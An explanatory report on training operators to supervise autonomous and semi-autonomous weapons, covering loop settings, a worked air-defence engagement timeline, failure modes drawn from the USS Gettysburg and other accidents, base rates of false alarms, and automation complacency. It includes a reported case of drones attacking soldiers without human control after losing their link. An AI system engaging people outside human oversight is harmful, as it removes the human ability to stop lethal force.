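# Training Operators to Control Autonomous Weapons: Complacency, System Limits and Failure Modes

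## Autonomous weapons, their operators and human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further action by an operator. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, which sets US military policy on such weapons. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that in November 2026 governments at UN-backed talks in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, but made no commitment to binding rules. The US definition may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review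 every year after that. The definitions below come from the 2023 text.

Armed forces need people to operate autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Pentagon officials setting up the new command planned to direct the services on career fields for robotics by early December 2026. Human control is the ability of people to understand, direct, limit and stop a weapon's use of force, and it depends partly on the operator.

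### Three kinds of system

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, is an autonomous weapon part of the time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that a person normally controls the gun directly. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track and engage, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun fires at incoming threats faster than any human could. The directive calls such weapons "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon systems because their design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Drones that strike on their own are newer than defensive guns like this, and activists cited by CNA say that fighters have used such drones in some conflict zones, though not yet widely.

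A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most guided missiles are semi-autonomous, including the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. The directive allows the system to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, as long as the operator chooses the targets. That choice must be fairly specific, so an operator can select a particular formation of tanks but not every tank of a given model.

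Whether some missiles count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on the crew as much as on the hardware. A missile that locks on after launch turns on its seeker in flight and homes in on what it finds. The Department of Defense counts it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it turns on. If a badly trained crew fired the same missile without following those procedures, the seeker could in effect determine the target.

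Decision-support systems propose or rank targets or actions and leave the decision to a person. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Such software is decision support as long as a person decides what to strike. According to *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, a system that uses machine learning to detect and classify a target, then waits for a person to decide, is not autonomous in itself.

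CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would classify much decision-support software as weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the American debate. The older distinction between decision-support software and autonomous weapons is still useful for training, because approving a machine's proposal and interrupting its action are different tasks.

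### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can stop it after activation, because the designers provided no way to do so, the radio link is down or there is no time.

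These are settings, and one weapon can pass through several of them in an afternoon. The operator of a Phalanx moves from in the loop to on the loop by changing the mode. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. A pilot who picks the target and then loses the link over that stretch has fired a semi-autonomous weapon but is out of the loop. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the stretch lasts 18 seconds, long enough for a civilian to walk into view. Too little time can have the same effect as a lost link. An operator who needs eight seconds to make sense of a radar track but has only five cannot stop the shot, even if the console has a control for doing so.

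Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, would drop the loop language. He points out that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not a human in the loop. In his view, the phrase falsely suggests continuous oversight of each weapon, which even ordinary guided missiles do not get. It also confuses two loops, that of the person who authorises a mission and that of the person who watches a particular weapon. A Bloomberg report of June 2026, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, supports his point about the confusion. The revised US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, while a Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if they refer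 to different loops. The labels are still useful for asking whether a given person can prevent a given shot, and they are used only in that sense here.

### One engagement, from detection to firing

Suppose a supervised air-defence system guards a ship, and its operator has put it in automatic mode. A missile approaches at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The radar detects it at 15 kilometres, 50 seconds before it would hit. The ship's interceptor flies at 600 metres per second and must be launched by the time the missile is 6 kilometres away. These figures and the times in the table are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, and they do not describe a real system. The order of the steps roughly follows the functions listed in the Department of Defense's definitions.

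| Time from detection | What the machine does | What the operator sees | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 s | Detection: separates an object from echoes off waves and weather | A new symbol, or nothing yet | Look at other sensors |
| 3–8 s | Tracking: joins repeated echoes into a track | Speed, height and heading | Select the track and compare it with known air routes |
| 8–15 s | Identification: compares the track with stored profiles and checks for a friendly or civilian signal | A label such as "hostile", perhaps without the evidence for it | Question the label, change it, ask another station |
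| 15–18 s | Ranking: places the track among other threats and assigns an interceptor | An alert and a place in the queue | Reorder the queue or remove the track |
| 18–30 s | Timing: counts down and launches | The countdown | Veto the launch or leave automatic mode |
| 30–37 s | Guidance: steers the interceptor to a meeting about 4 km from the ship | Two tracks converging | Abort, if the design allows it |
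| 37–50 s | Assessment: checks whether the threat is gone and fires again if it is not | A result or a fresh alert | Veto the second shot |

The operator has 15 seconds after the label appears to disagree with it. If four missiles arrive together, that leaves less than four seconds for each. A missile three times as fast would cover the whole 15 kilometres in under 17 seconds, and the defender would have to launch before the machine in this example had finished ranking its targets. Designers would need to shorten every step, including the operator's. Crews switch on automatic modes because of this time pressure, so they tend to be supervising when they have the least time to do it.

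The setting also changes what happens when an operator is inattentive. In the loop, no interceptor launches without the operator's approval, so a real missile may hit the ship. On the loop, the interceptor launches unless the operator vetoes it, and it may hit an airliner that the system has mislabelled. Vetoing a correct engagement also exposes the crew to attack. The operator therefore has no safe default and must quickly judge whether the label is right.

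Everything the operator knows about the track comes through the interface, which consists of the displays and controls that connect person and machine. Puscas names three properties that matter for control: observability (being able to monitor the system's status), predictability (understanding how it behaves) and directability (being able to influence it). The right-hand columns of the table correspond to observability and directability, but no column corresponds to predictability. A good display can help with predictability, but the operator has to start learning how the identification software behaves before those 15 seconds begin.

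### Operators and commanders

The operator is the person who activates, supervises or can stop the weapon during use. The commander authorises its use and sets its limits, such as the area, the hours and the kinds of target. The Department of Defense names the two separately throughout its directive and wants both to be able to exercise judgement over the use of force.

On a ship with a Phalanx, a commander authorises the use of the gun to protect the ship, and an operator decides when to switch it to automatic mode. Horowitz also imagines weapons that leave the operator less to do. One is an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker that would search for its own target where radio links do not work. A commander would authorise force and an operator would launch the missile, but nobody could recall it afterwards. Another is an uncrewed aircraft with authority to attack enemy bombers, which would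 launch its own missiles. Horowitz mentions no operator in this case and holds the commander who sent the aircraft accountable. Console training would help little here, though the commander would need to know much of what an operator knows about the machine.

### Why evidence about automation matters here

Much of what researchers know about people who supervise machines comes from cockpits, control rooms and cars, where the machines are mostly automated rather than autonomous. As Puscas uses the word, automation generally refers to deterministic, predictable systems, in which the same input leads to the same output. Autonomous systems are less predictable, though how much less depends on the system.

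She argues that the older evidence is still useful because the person at the controls often cannot see the difference and runs into very similar problems. The operator in the example sees "hostile" and a countdown, whether a fixed rule or a neural network produced the label. In both cases, the operator must stay alert for hours and then judge in seconds. Findings that depend on human attention should therefore carry over fairly well.

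Findings from civilian studies are less likely to hold for weapons when they depend on the machine's behaviour or the setting. An operator's past experience can mislead if the system keeps learning or gets new software between patrols. Enemies also try to make weapons fail, a problem airline crews seldom face. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure. A driver who distrusts the car's steering can usually take the wheel and slow down, but an operator who distrusts an air-defence system may face a choice in which either option could get people killed. Civilian studies are probably a better guide to the direction of an effect in combat than to its size.

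### The operator's state of mind

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The standard account, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, such as a track at a particular height and speed. Level 2 is understanding what it means, for example that the track lies on a civilian air route and is climbing. Level 3 is projecting what comes next, for example that the track will pass well clear of the ship. An operator can read every number on the display correctly and never get beyond level 1. Puscas notes that enough situation awareness also helps a person realise when events have gone beyond what the automation can handle.

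A mental model is what the operator believes about how the system behaves and when it fails, for instance that it tends to mislabel slow aircraft near the coast. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current conditions. Operators who trust the system too much let wrong engagements through, while those who trust it too little veto correct ones or turn the system off.

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means following the system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. The two overlap but can occur separately. A complacent operator never opens the details of a track, while a biased one may open them, see that the aircraft is climbing along an air route, and still accept the system's "hostile" label.

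The operator need not exercise all of the human control over a weapon. In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed three practical measures, which Puscas sets out: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where people use it; and human involvement during use, such as supervision. Designers and commanders can fix the targets and the area in advance, but supervision falls to the operator. Specialists disagree about how much human control can rest on a trained operator. Some would rely heavily on operators, provided that the crews are expert. Others would redesign the operator's task before training anyone for it, or would look for the decisive human judgement earlier, in the commander's authorisation. Some hold that no amount of training can replace legal limits on the weapons.

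## What operators must know: division of functions, limits and failures

A person who supervises an autonomous weapon needs to know which tasks the machine is currently doing, in what conditions it works and how it fails. Puscas writes that operators must first understand the system's functional bounds and its functional allocation, meaning the division of tasks between human and machine. The 2023 text of the US directive, which Scharre (2023) annotates, puts part of the burden on designers. It calls for an interface that clearly shows which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform.

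The crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg lacked much of this knowledge on 22 December 2024, when the ship shot down a US Navy F/A-18 jet returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The cruiser carries Aegis, a highly automated system that tracks aircraft, ships and missiles and controls weapons against them. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire. Although a person made that decision, not an autonomous weapon, an operator supervising an automatic mode would depend on the same kinds of sensors, data links and labels that misled this crew.

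### Who does what in each mode

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the same three loop settings to compare the risks of autonomous systems. The table below shows how work is divided under each setting for the ship's air-defence system in the earlier example. Real systems differ, so a syllabus would need a similar table for each weapon.

| Function | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
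|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine detects; operator checks other sensors | Machine detects; operator watches for gaps in coverage | Machine |
| Track | Machine tracks; operator corrects errors before approving | Machine tracks; operator must spot errors before launch | Machine |
| Identify | Machine proposes a label; operator confirms or changes it | Machine's label stands unless the operator changes it | Machine, using target profiles that people set beforehand |
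| Prioritise | Machine suggests an order; operator chooses | Machine ranks threats and assigns interceptors; operator can reorder | Machine |
| Fire | Operator approves each launch | Machine launches unless the operator vetoes | Machine |
| Assess | Machine reports; operator decides on a second shot | Machine fires again unless the operator vetoes | Machine; people learn the result later |
| Abort | Operator withholds approval, or aborts in flight if the design allows | Operator vetoes, leaves automatic mode or aborts in flight | Nobody; only limits set beforehand, such as flight time, end the attack |

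In the first four rows, the machine does much the same work in every mode, but the operator's duties change. Switching to automatic mode replaces the duty to approve with a duty to veto and sets a deadline for checking the identification. In the earlier example, that deadline was 15 seconds after the label appeared.

An operator who is out of the loop does all their work before activation, checking the target profiles, the area, the time limit and the friendly traffic. Crews may need to learn this mode too, because the revised US targeting doctrine, as described by NDTV, acknowledges that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

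Sometimes the machine changes the mode. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, proposes AI that detects its own uncertainty, alerts the operator and reverts to manual operation. This safeguard is sensible, but it gives the operator several duties at once, when the information is at its worst. In 2009, the airspeed indicators on Air France Flight 447 froze while it was over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. Scharre recounts that the pilots recognised the loss of the indicators within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally, but then made a series of errors that stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Weapon operators need to practise the first seconds after the system returns control, starting with a check of which instruments still work.

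A crew must also decide who can stop a shot. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that on the night of the Gettysburg accident, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Crews can rehearse their response to such a call. Anyone who hears it should repeat it, and the person at the weapon console should stop firing before asking for an explanation.

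Delay in correcting a faulty weapon is dangerous because the weapon can keep firing. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before someone corrects it. This depends on the armament, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board, the weapon's range and the time between failure and correction. Suppose a supervised gun is mislabelling aircraft and starts a new engagement every four seconds, and its operator needs 20 seconds to see the pattern and switch it off. By then the gun will have started five wrong engagements. If each engagement required approval, an alert operator could stop after the first.

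### Operating limits

Operating limits are the conditions in which testers have tried a system and can expect it to work. The Department of Defense requires demonstrations of a weapon's performance under realistic conditions. Operators need the test results in a form they can compare with what their displays show, preferably as numbers.

For example, if heavy rain or clutter (unwanted echoes from waves, land or weather) cuts the detection range in the earlier engagement from 15 kilometres to 10, the missile reaches the 6-kilometre line, the last point for launching the interceptor, about 13 seconds after detection. That is two seconds before the label appears. An operator who needs eight seconds to check a label needs the radar to detect the missile at about 13 kilometres. At shorter ranges the operator doesn't have enough time to check the label and so can't really supervise the engagement.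 The crew should know that minimum range before rain or clutter reduces detection range.

The crew's own actions can also reduce coverage. Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored that coverage only shortly before the engagements, according to The War Zone. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. An operator who knew only the range in the manual would have overestimated what the ship could detect.

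A crew also needs to know which functions depend on a communications network and how much each one loses without it. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16, the network US ships and aircraft use to share positions and other data, was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. It had performed poorly for weeks beforehand.

Test results also depend on the target and the tactics. Johnson presents a simulation of a ship defending itself with a laser against a swarm of drones, in which machine-learning algorithms predicted whether the ship would win. One algorithm was right in 33 of the 34 runs where the ship shot at the armed drone first, but in only 27 of the 35 where it shot at the nearest drone first. Its combined accuracy of 87% is too low for the first tactic and too high for the second. This small study of decision support tested predictions of battles rather than the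 identification of targets, but a single accuracy figure for a weapon could mislead in the same way. Operators should see separate results for small boats, slow aircraft and drones, and a list of the target types that testers never tried.

Limits on area and time determine how many wrong targets a weapon can find. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. Crews fire the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, and dives into a radar when it finds one. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would be more likely to come across a friendly or civilian object and mistake it for a target. At launch, the HARM's operator can judge whether a particular radar stands among houses. The Harpy's operator can judge only the general risk of attacking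 radars in the area, and has to consider who might enter it over the next two and a half hours.

Operators cannot be given a complete list of a system's limits. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on the type's first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computers shut down. Everyone knew about the line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Scharre also reports that even rigorously tested code has, in good cases, between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. At those rates, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines, would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may be harmless, but nobody can tell the operator what the others are.

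### Failure modes

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) divides an air-defence engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and examines the safety concerns at each stage. Johnson groups failures by whether they originate in equipment, AI programming, interaction between people and machines, or enemy attack. Operators seldom know the origin at first and have to work back to it from what they see on a display, which may look normal. Procedures differ between weapons, so the responses below are starting points for drills.

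Misidentification means giving a real object the wrong label. Poor sensor data or a crew's expectations can cause it. Gettysburg's system labelled the two returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who were attacking the fleet. An operator would see a normal symbol, perhaps with a speed or height that does not fit it. In 1988 another Aegis ship, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Puscas writes that the ship's complex display made the controllers think the airliner was descending towards them when it was moving away. The operator should look for evidence that the label is not based on, such as the change in height over several seconds, the civilian air routes or the list of friendly flights. If that evidence contradicts the label, the operator should veto the engagement and leave the system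 running against other threats.

When tracks are confused, the label may be correct but attached to the wrong object. If two aircraft pass close together, or two sensors disagree about a position, the machine may swap their tracks or show one aircraft twice. Gettysburg's Identification Friend or Foe equipment (IFF), which sends out a coded query and listens for a friendly reply, was producing "spiral tracks" and failing to match the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. On the screen, a confused track may jump, double or turn more sharply than any aircraft can. An operator who sees this should discard the label and identify the object again. When asking another station for help, the operator should give the object's position as well as its track number, in case the two consoles use the same number for different objects.

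Stale data is old information that looks current because the last value stays on the screen after a sensor stops or a link drops. Gettysburg's IFF display had this fault too. The main sign is a lack of change, such as a speed that never varies or a symbol that stays still and then jumps. For a missile flying at 300 metres per second, a position ten seconds old is wrong by 3 kilometres. Operators should check the time of the last update and query the object again. People can also rely on stale information. Observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and a call to the carrier would have been the quickest way to find out that they had not.

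The US directive lists human error and faulty human–machine interaction among the causes of weapon failure, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes. One example is mode confusion, in which an operator believes that the machine is in one mode while it is in another, because an earlier watch or the machine itself changed the setting. Puscas cites preliminary research on cars that places the danger between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is more automated than it is. A weapon crew may wait for a launch that the machine will not make without approval, or may mistake a countdown to launch for a request for approval. Crews can have very little time to resolve the confusion. In the 2003 Patriot shoot-downs of two friendly aircraft, they had 10 seconds to veto the computer. Operators should read the mode indicator aloud at every change of watch and when the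 machine does something unexpected. The handover should include known faults. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF malfunction.

Jamming, distance or broken equipment can cut a remote weapon's communications, leaving its operator with a frozen picture, a warning or no reply to commands. The weapon may then return, circle or attack on its own, depending on its programming. A June 2026 report claimed that ten Ukrainian drones had attacked without a human in the loop. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian drone developer's account that the drones had lost their link and then used onboard AI to find and engage Russian soldiers. An operator must learn before launch what the weapon will do without its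 link. If contact fails, the operator can hold back other weapons of the same type, warn friendly forces about the area and the remaining flight time, and assume that any veto has not arrived until the weapon confirms it.

Enemy deception is hard to detect because the display may look normal. Scharre includes hacking, spoofing and studying the system's predictable behaviour to find ways to trick it. Johnson adds corrupt data and insiders. The best clue is a disagreement between sensors that work in different ways, for example when the radar shows four aircraft and the infrared camera shows one. The operator should then tell other crews, trust neither sensor until a third source settles the question and, if the threat permits, return that sector to manual approval. A second display fed by the same radar does not help, because it shows the same false data.

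A system that learned from examples may give a wrong answer with full confidence in conditions unlike its training data. Johnson names several causes, including data that do not represent all scenarios, a shortage of rare cases and overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks mistook patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines for animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. An operator may therefore see a steady label and a high score even when the system is wrong, and has to look for warning signs in the situation, such as an unfamiliar type of drone, a dust storm, or a fishing fleet where the testers had open sea. If the conditions fall outside the tested limits, the operator should disregard the score and either identify the object by other means or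 leave automatic mode.

Interactions between linked systems can cause a failure even when each part behaves as its designers intended. Cruz and colleagues give the example of two AI aids that disagree, so that the system might choose the wrong action and a threat could get through. Scharre's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a leaking seal set off a chain of faults and automatic responses within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was open, partly because a repair tag hid one indicator light and another light had failed. A weapon crew facing a similar chain would see many alarms at once, or contradictory advice. The crew should disconnect the suspect system from the others where possible, work from a sensor that it has checked independently,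 and find out whether ships with the same software have the same fault.

Several of these failures occurred at once on Gettysburg. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the watch team did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. Knowing each failure separately would have solved only part of the problem, because the cruiser had operated with the rest of its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. One official on the group's staff wished for a joint exercise longer than two days, with time to find out what did not work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of integrated training and of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.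 A syllabus should therefore include exercises in which instructors break the IFF or the data link without warning and the whole team has to notice.

### How often a "hostile" label is right

Even a system with no faults, working well within its limits, raises false alarms. How far an operator should believe an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. Suppose a system labels 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of the others "hostile". If few tracks are hostile, fewer than 99% of those labels will be correct, though many people would conclude that the label is 99% reliable.

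If 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, a system that flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of the others will raise, on average, 9.9 true alarms and 9.9 false ones. An operator who sees the label "hostile" therefore has about a one in two chance of looking at a hostile track. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, the same system will raise 99 true alarms and 9 false ones, and the label will be right 92% of the time.

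| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of "hostile" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The general formula for the share of hostile labels that are correct is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* is the share of hostile tracks that the system flags and *f* is the share of other tracks that it flags by mistake. Operators need not calculate this at the console, but they should have a sense of how the result changes. If clutter raises *f* from 1% to 5% while 10 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, a hostile label is right only one time in six.

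The system is far more reliable when it leaves a track unflagged than when it raises an alarm. When 10 tracks are hostile, it leaves about 980 tracks unflagged, and on average only 0.1 of those is hostile. An operator short of time should therefore spend it on the alarms, unless there is reason to think an enemy is imitating friendly aircraft.

A second, independent check makes a "hostile" label much more reliable. Suppose another sensor with the same error rates examines the 19.8 tracks that the first one flagged. It confirms 9.8 of the hostile tracks and only 0.1 of the others, so a track that both sensors label "hostile" is hostile 99% of the time. This holds only if the sensors' errors are independent. If both labels rest on the same radar echo or the same faulty IFF reply, the second may add little.

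The base rate of hostile objects can vary across a single screen. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, missiles and drones were heading for the fleet, which made an alarm more believable. But near the carrier, when its aircraft were due back, a large share of the tracks would have been friendly. Operators need to consider how common hostile objects are at that place and time. They can learn the wrong base rate from exercises, since instructors tend to fill these with attacks to make good use of the time. A crew that has trained with 100 hostile tracks in every 1,000 will have learned to expect nine in ten hostile labels to be correct, but on a quiet patrol half of them may be wrong.

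### Systems that change after training

An operator's mental model of a system is formed in training, and an ordinary software update can make it wrong. After the Gettysburg accident, the US Navy found that the IFF fault affected other ships. A senior officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis. Such repairs change how a crew should read its display. When a ship's IFF often drops out, the lack of a friendly reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but it becomes stronger evidence once the fault is repaired. An operator who learned on the old version to ignore missing replies might ignore one that mattered. Puscas warns about this kind of "habit transfer" when people move to a new interface, because they tend to fall back on the older model.

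Operators are slow to discover from experience at the console that a system has changed. If an update accidentally doubled the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, and 10 in 1,000 tracks were hostile, a "hostile" label would be right a third of the time instead of half. But in a watch with 100 harmless tracks, the operator would expect two false alarms instead of one. The old version would produce two or more in about a quarter of such watches anyway, so the operator would have no good reason to suspect the software.

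Training operators is even harder when systems keep learning in the field. In her 2022 study, Puscas explains that such a system learns differently in different environments, so its behaviour in training may not match its behaviour in operation. Mennatallah El-Assady, a specialist she interviewed, pointed out that the operator's mental model, the facts on the ground and the AI model may all be changing at the same time.

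Often the developers cannot describe the new behaviour either. A programmer who changes a written rule can explain how the system's behaviour will change. A neural network, however, stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights. Training on new data changes many of them at once, and no single weight contains an instruction such as "treat slow aircraft near the coast as civilian". Developers can compare the old and new networks on the same test cases, but they cannot list every case in which the two would differ. Engineers' habits may make this worse. Another of Puscas's interviewees observed that engineers often stress where a system works best and find it difficult to be open about its weaknesses.

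The problem has become more pressing since 2022, though the evidence is still thin. Writing in 2026 for Homeland Security Newswire, Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad distinguishes static AI systems, trained on a fixed set of data, from those that keep learning after deployment. Most are static, and testers can measure their performance in known scenarios. If a system keeps learning, its certification covers only how it behaved on the day of the test. An enemy can also use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort what it learns. An attacker might fly harmless drones along one route for weeks until the system treated that route as safe. Areej's recent examples from Ukraine involve drones that attacked without a human operator, but she makes clear that they were not adapting to battlefield data. Her warning about learning weapons is therefore not yet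 supported by evidence from combat.

One practical remedy for systems that change in steps is a version notice, which would list for crews what has changed, which situations now produce different labels and which operating limits testers have not rechecked. The Pentagon has begun to require some of the necessary records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, under which software teams that use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. People must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These records serve the people who build software and assess its risks, so someone would still have to turn them into a page that an operator can read before a watch.

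Reading a notice is unlikely to undo a habit, so retraining should concentrate on cases in which the old and new versions behave differently. Crews could replay recorded tracks on both versions and predict each label before it appears, to find out where their expectations are out of date. Before operators supervise automatic mode again, a requalification test would check whether they can catch the new version's errors in the time available. Puscas thinks armed forces will have to reconsider the length of training and the intervals between training updates. A new colour on the display might need only a notice, but any change to identification or to the conditions for firing should require a test.

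Puscas also expects operators and AI systems to train together, in live exercises and simulations. Each person would need to understand their own role, the AI system, how to interact with it and how to work with the rest of the team. She says research on such training is at an early stage. The approach is promising for a static system, because the crew will use the same system at sea that it trained with, but this advantage fades if the system keeps learning after the exercise.

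Frequent updates also make testing harder. To be 95% confident that a new version mislabels fewer than 1% of harmless tracks, testers would need about 300 such tracks in a row without a false alarm. Repeating the test for five types of aircraft in four kinds of weather would take 6,000 tracks. A weapon that adjusted itself every day would change before testers could finish. If each unit learned from its own surroundings, two ships in the same fleet would soon have different systems under the same name, and a version notice could not reliably describe either.

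The obvious solution is to switch off learning during operations. The weapon would record data on patrol, developers would retrain it ashore, and crews would qualify on each new version before using it. An enemy who found a weakness could exploit it until the next release, but operators would at least supervise a tested system that they have had a chance to learn.

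## How complacency weakens oversight

An operator can know a system thoroughly and still stop checking it. Suppose the supervised air-defence system in the earlier example works well for months. On the first patrol, the operator opens every labelled track and compares it with the air routes. Almost every label is right, so the operator finds few errors, and meanwhile radio calls and log entries pile up. By the tenth patrol, the operator opens only one track in five.

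An operator who checks less also sees fewer of the system's mistakes, most of which do no visible harm. For example, the system may label a coastguard aircraft "hostile" for a minute, then correct itself before the aircraft comes within range. An operator who never opened that track doesn't learn of the mistake, so the system seems more reliable than it is. The operator then trusts it more and checks even less. Suppose the system later labels an airliner "hostile" and begins its 15-second countdown. The operator looks up late, has no clear idea where the aircraft came from, and hasn't vetoed an engagement since training, so the countdown runs out before they act.

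Most of the evidence for this chain of events comes from experiments on students using desktop flight simulators, and each experiment tests only one or two of the steps.

### Four separate problems

People often use "complacency" for four problems that arise in different ways.

| Problem | What goes wrong | When it appears | Example on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The operator checks too seldom | After a run of steady performance, mostly when other tasks compete for attention | Never opens the track |
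| Automation bias | The operator follows the machine instead of other evidence | At the moment of decision | Opens the track but accepts "hostile" against the evidence |
| Loss of vigilance | Attention to a quiet display fades | Within a single watch | Looks at the screen but misses a new symbol |
| Loss of manual skill | The operator can no longer do the task well by hand | Over weeks or months without practice | Notices the error, takes over and selects the wrong track |

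Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Complacency also causes errors of omission, which is one reason people confuse it with automation bias.

Operators can lose vigilance whether or not they trust the system. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on earlier laboratory studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An operator who deeply distrusts a weapon would still struggle to monitor a quiet screen for a whole shift.

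### Steady reliability and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

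After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could therefore see the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to the tracking and the fuel. This distinguishes complacency from loss of vigilance, which can set in when a person has nothing else to do.

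Bainbridge rejected the idea that designers should make a system fail now and then to keep its crew alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. A deliberate failure in a weapon could also kill someone.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and explained both with a single model of attention. People have limited attention, and how much they give to checking the machine depends on its record, their attitude to technology and their workload. Under pressure, they shift attention from the machine to the tasks they must do by hand, so they look at the underlying data less often, or look without taking it in. If the machine is right, nothing bad happens, which encourages them to give it even less attention next time. If it is wrong, they make an error of omission or commission. The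 review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

On this account, telling an operator to pay more attention to the labels is of limited use unless somebody else answers the radio.

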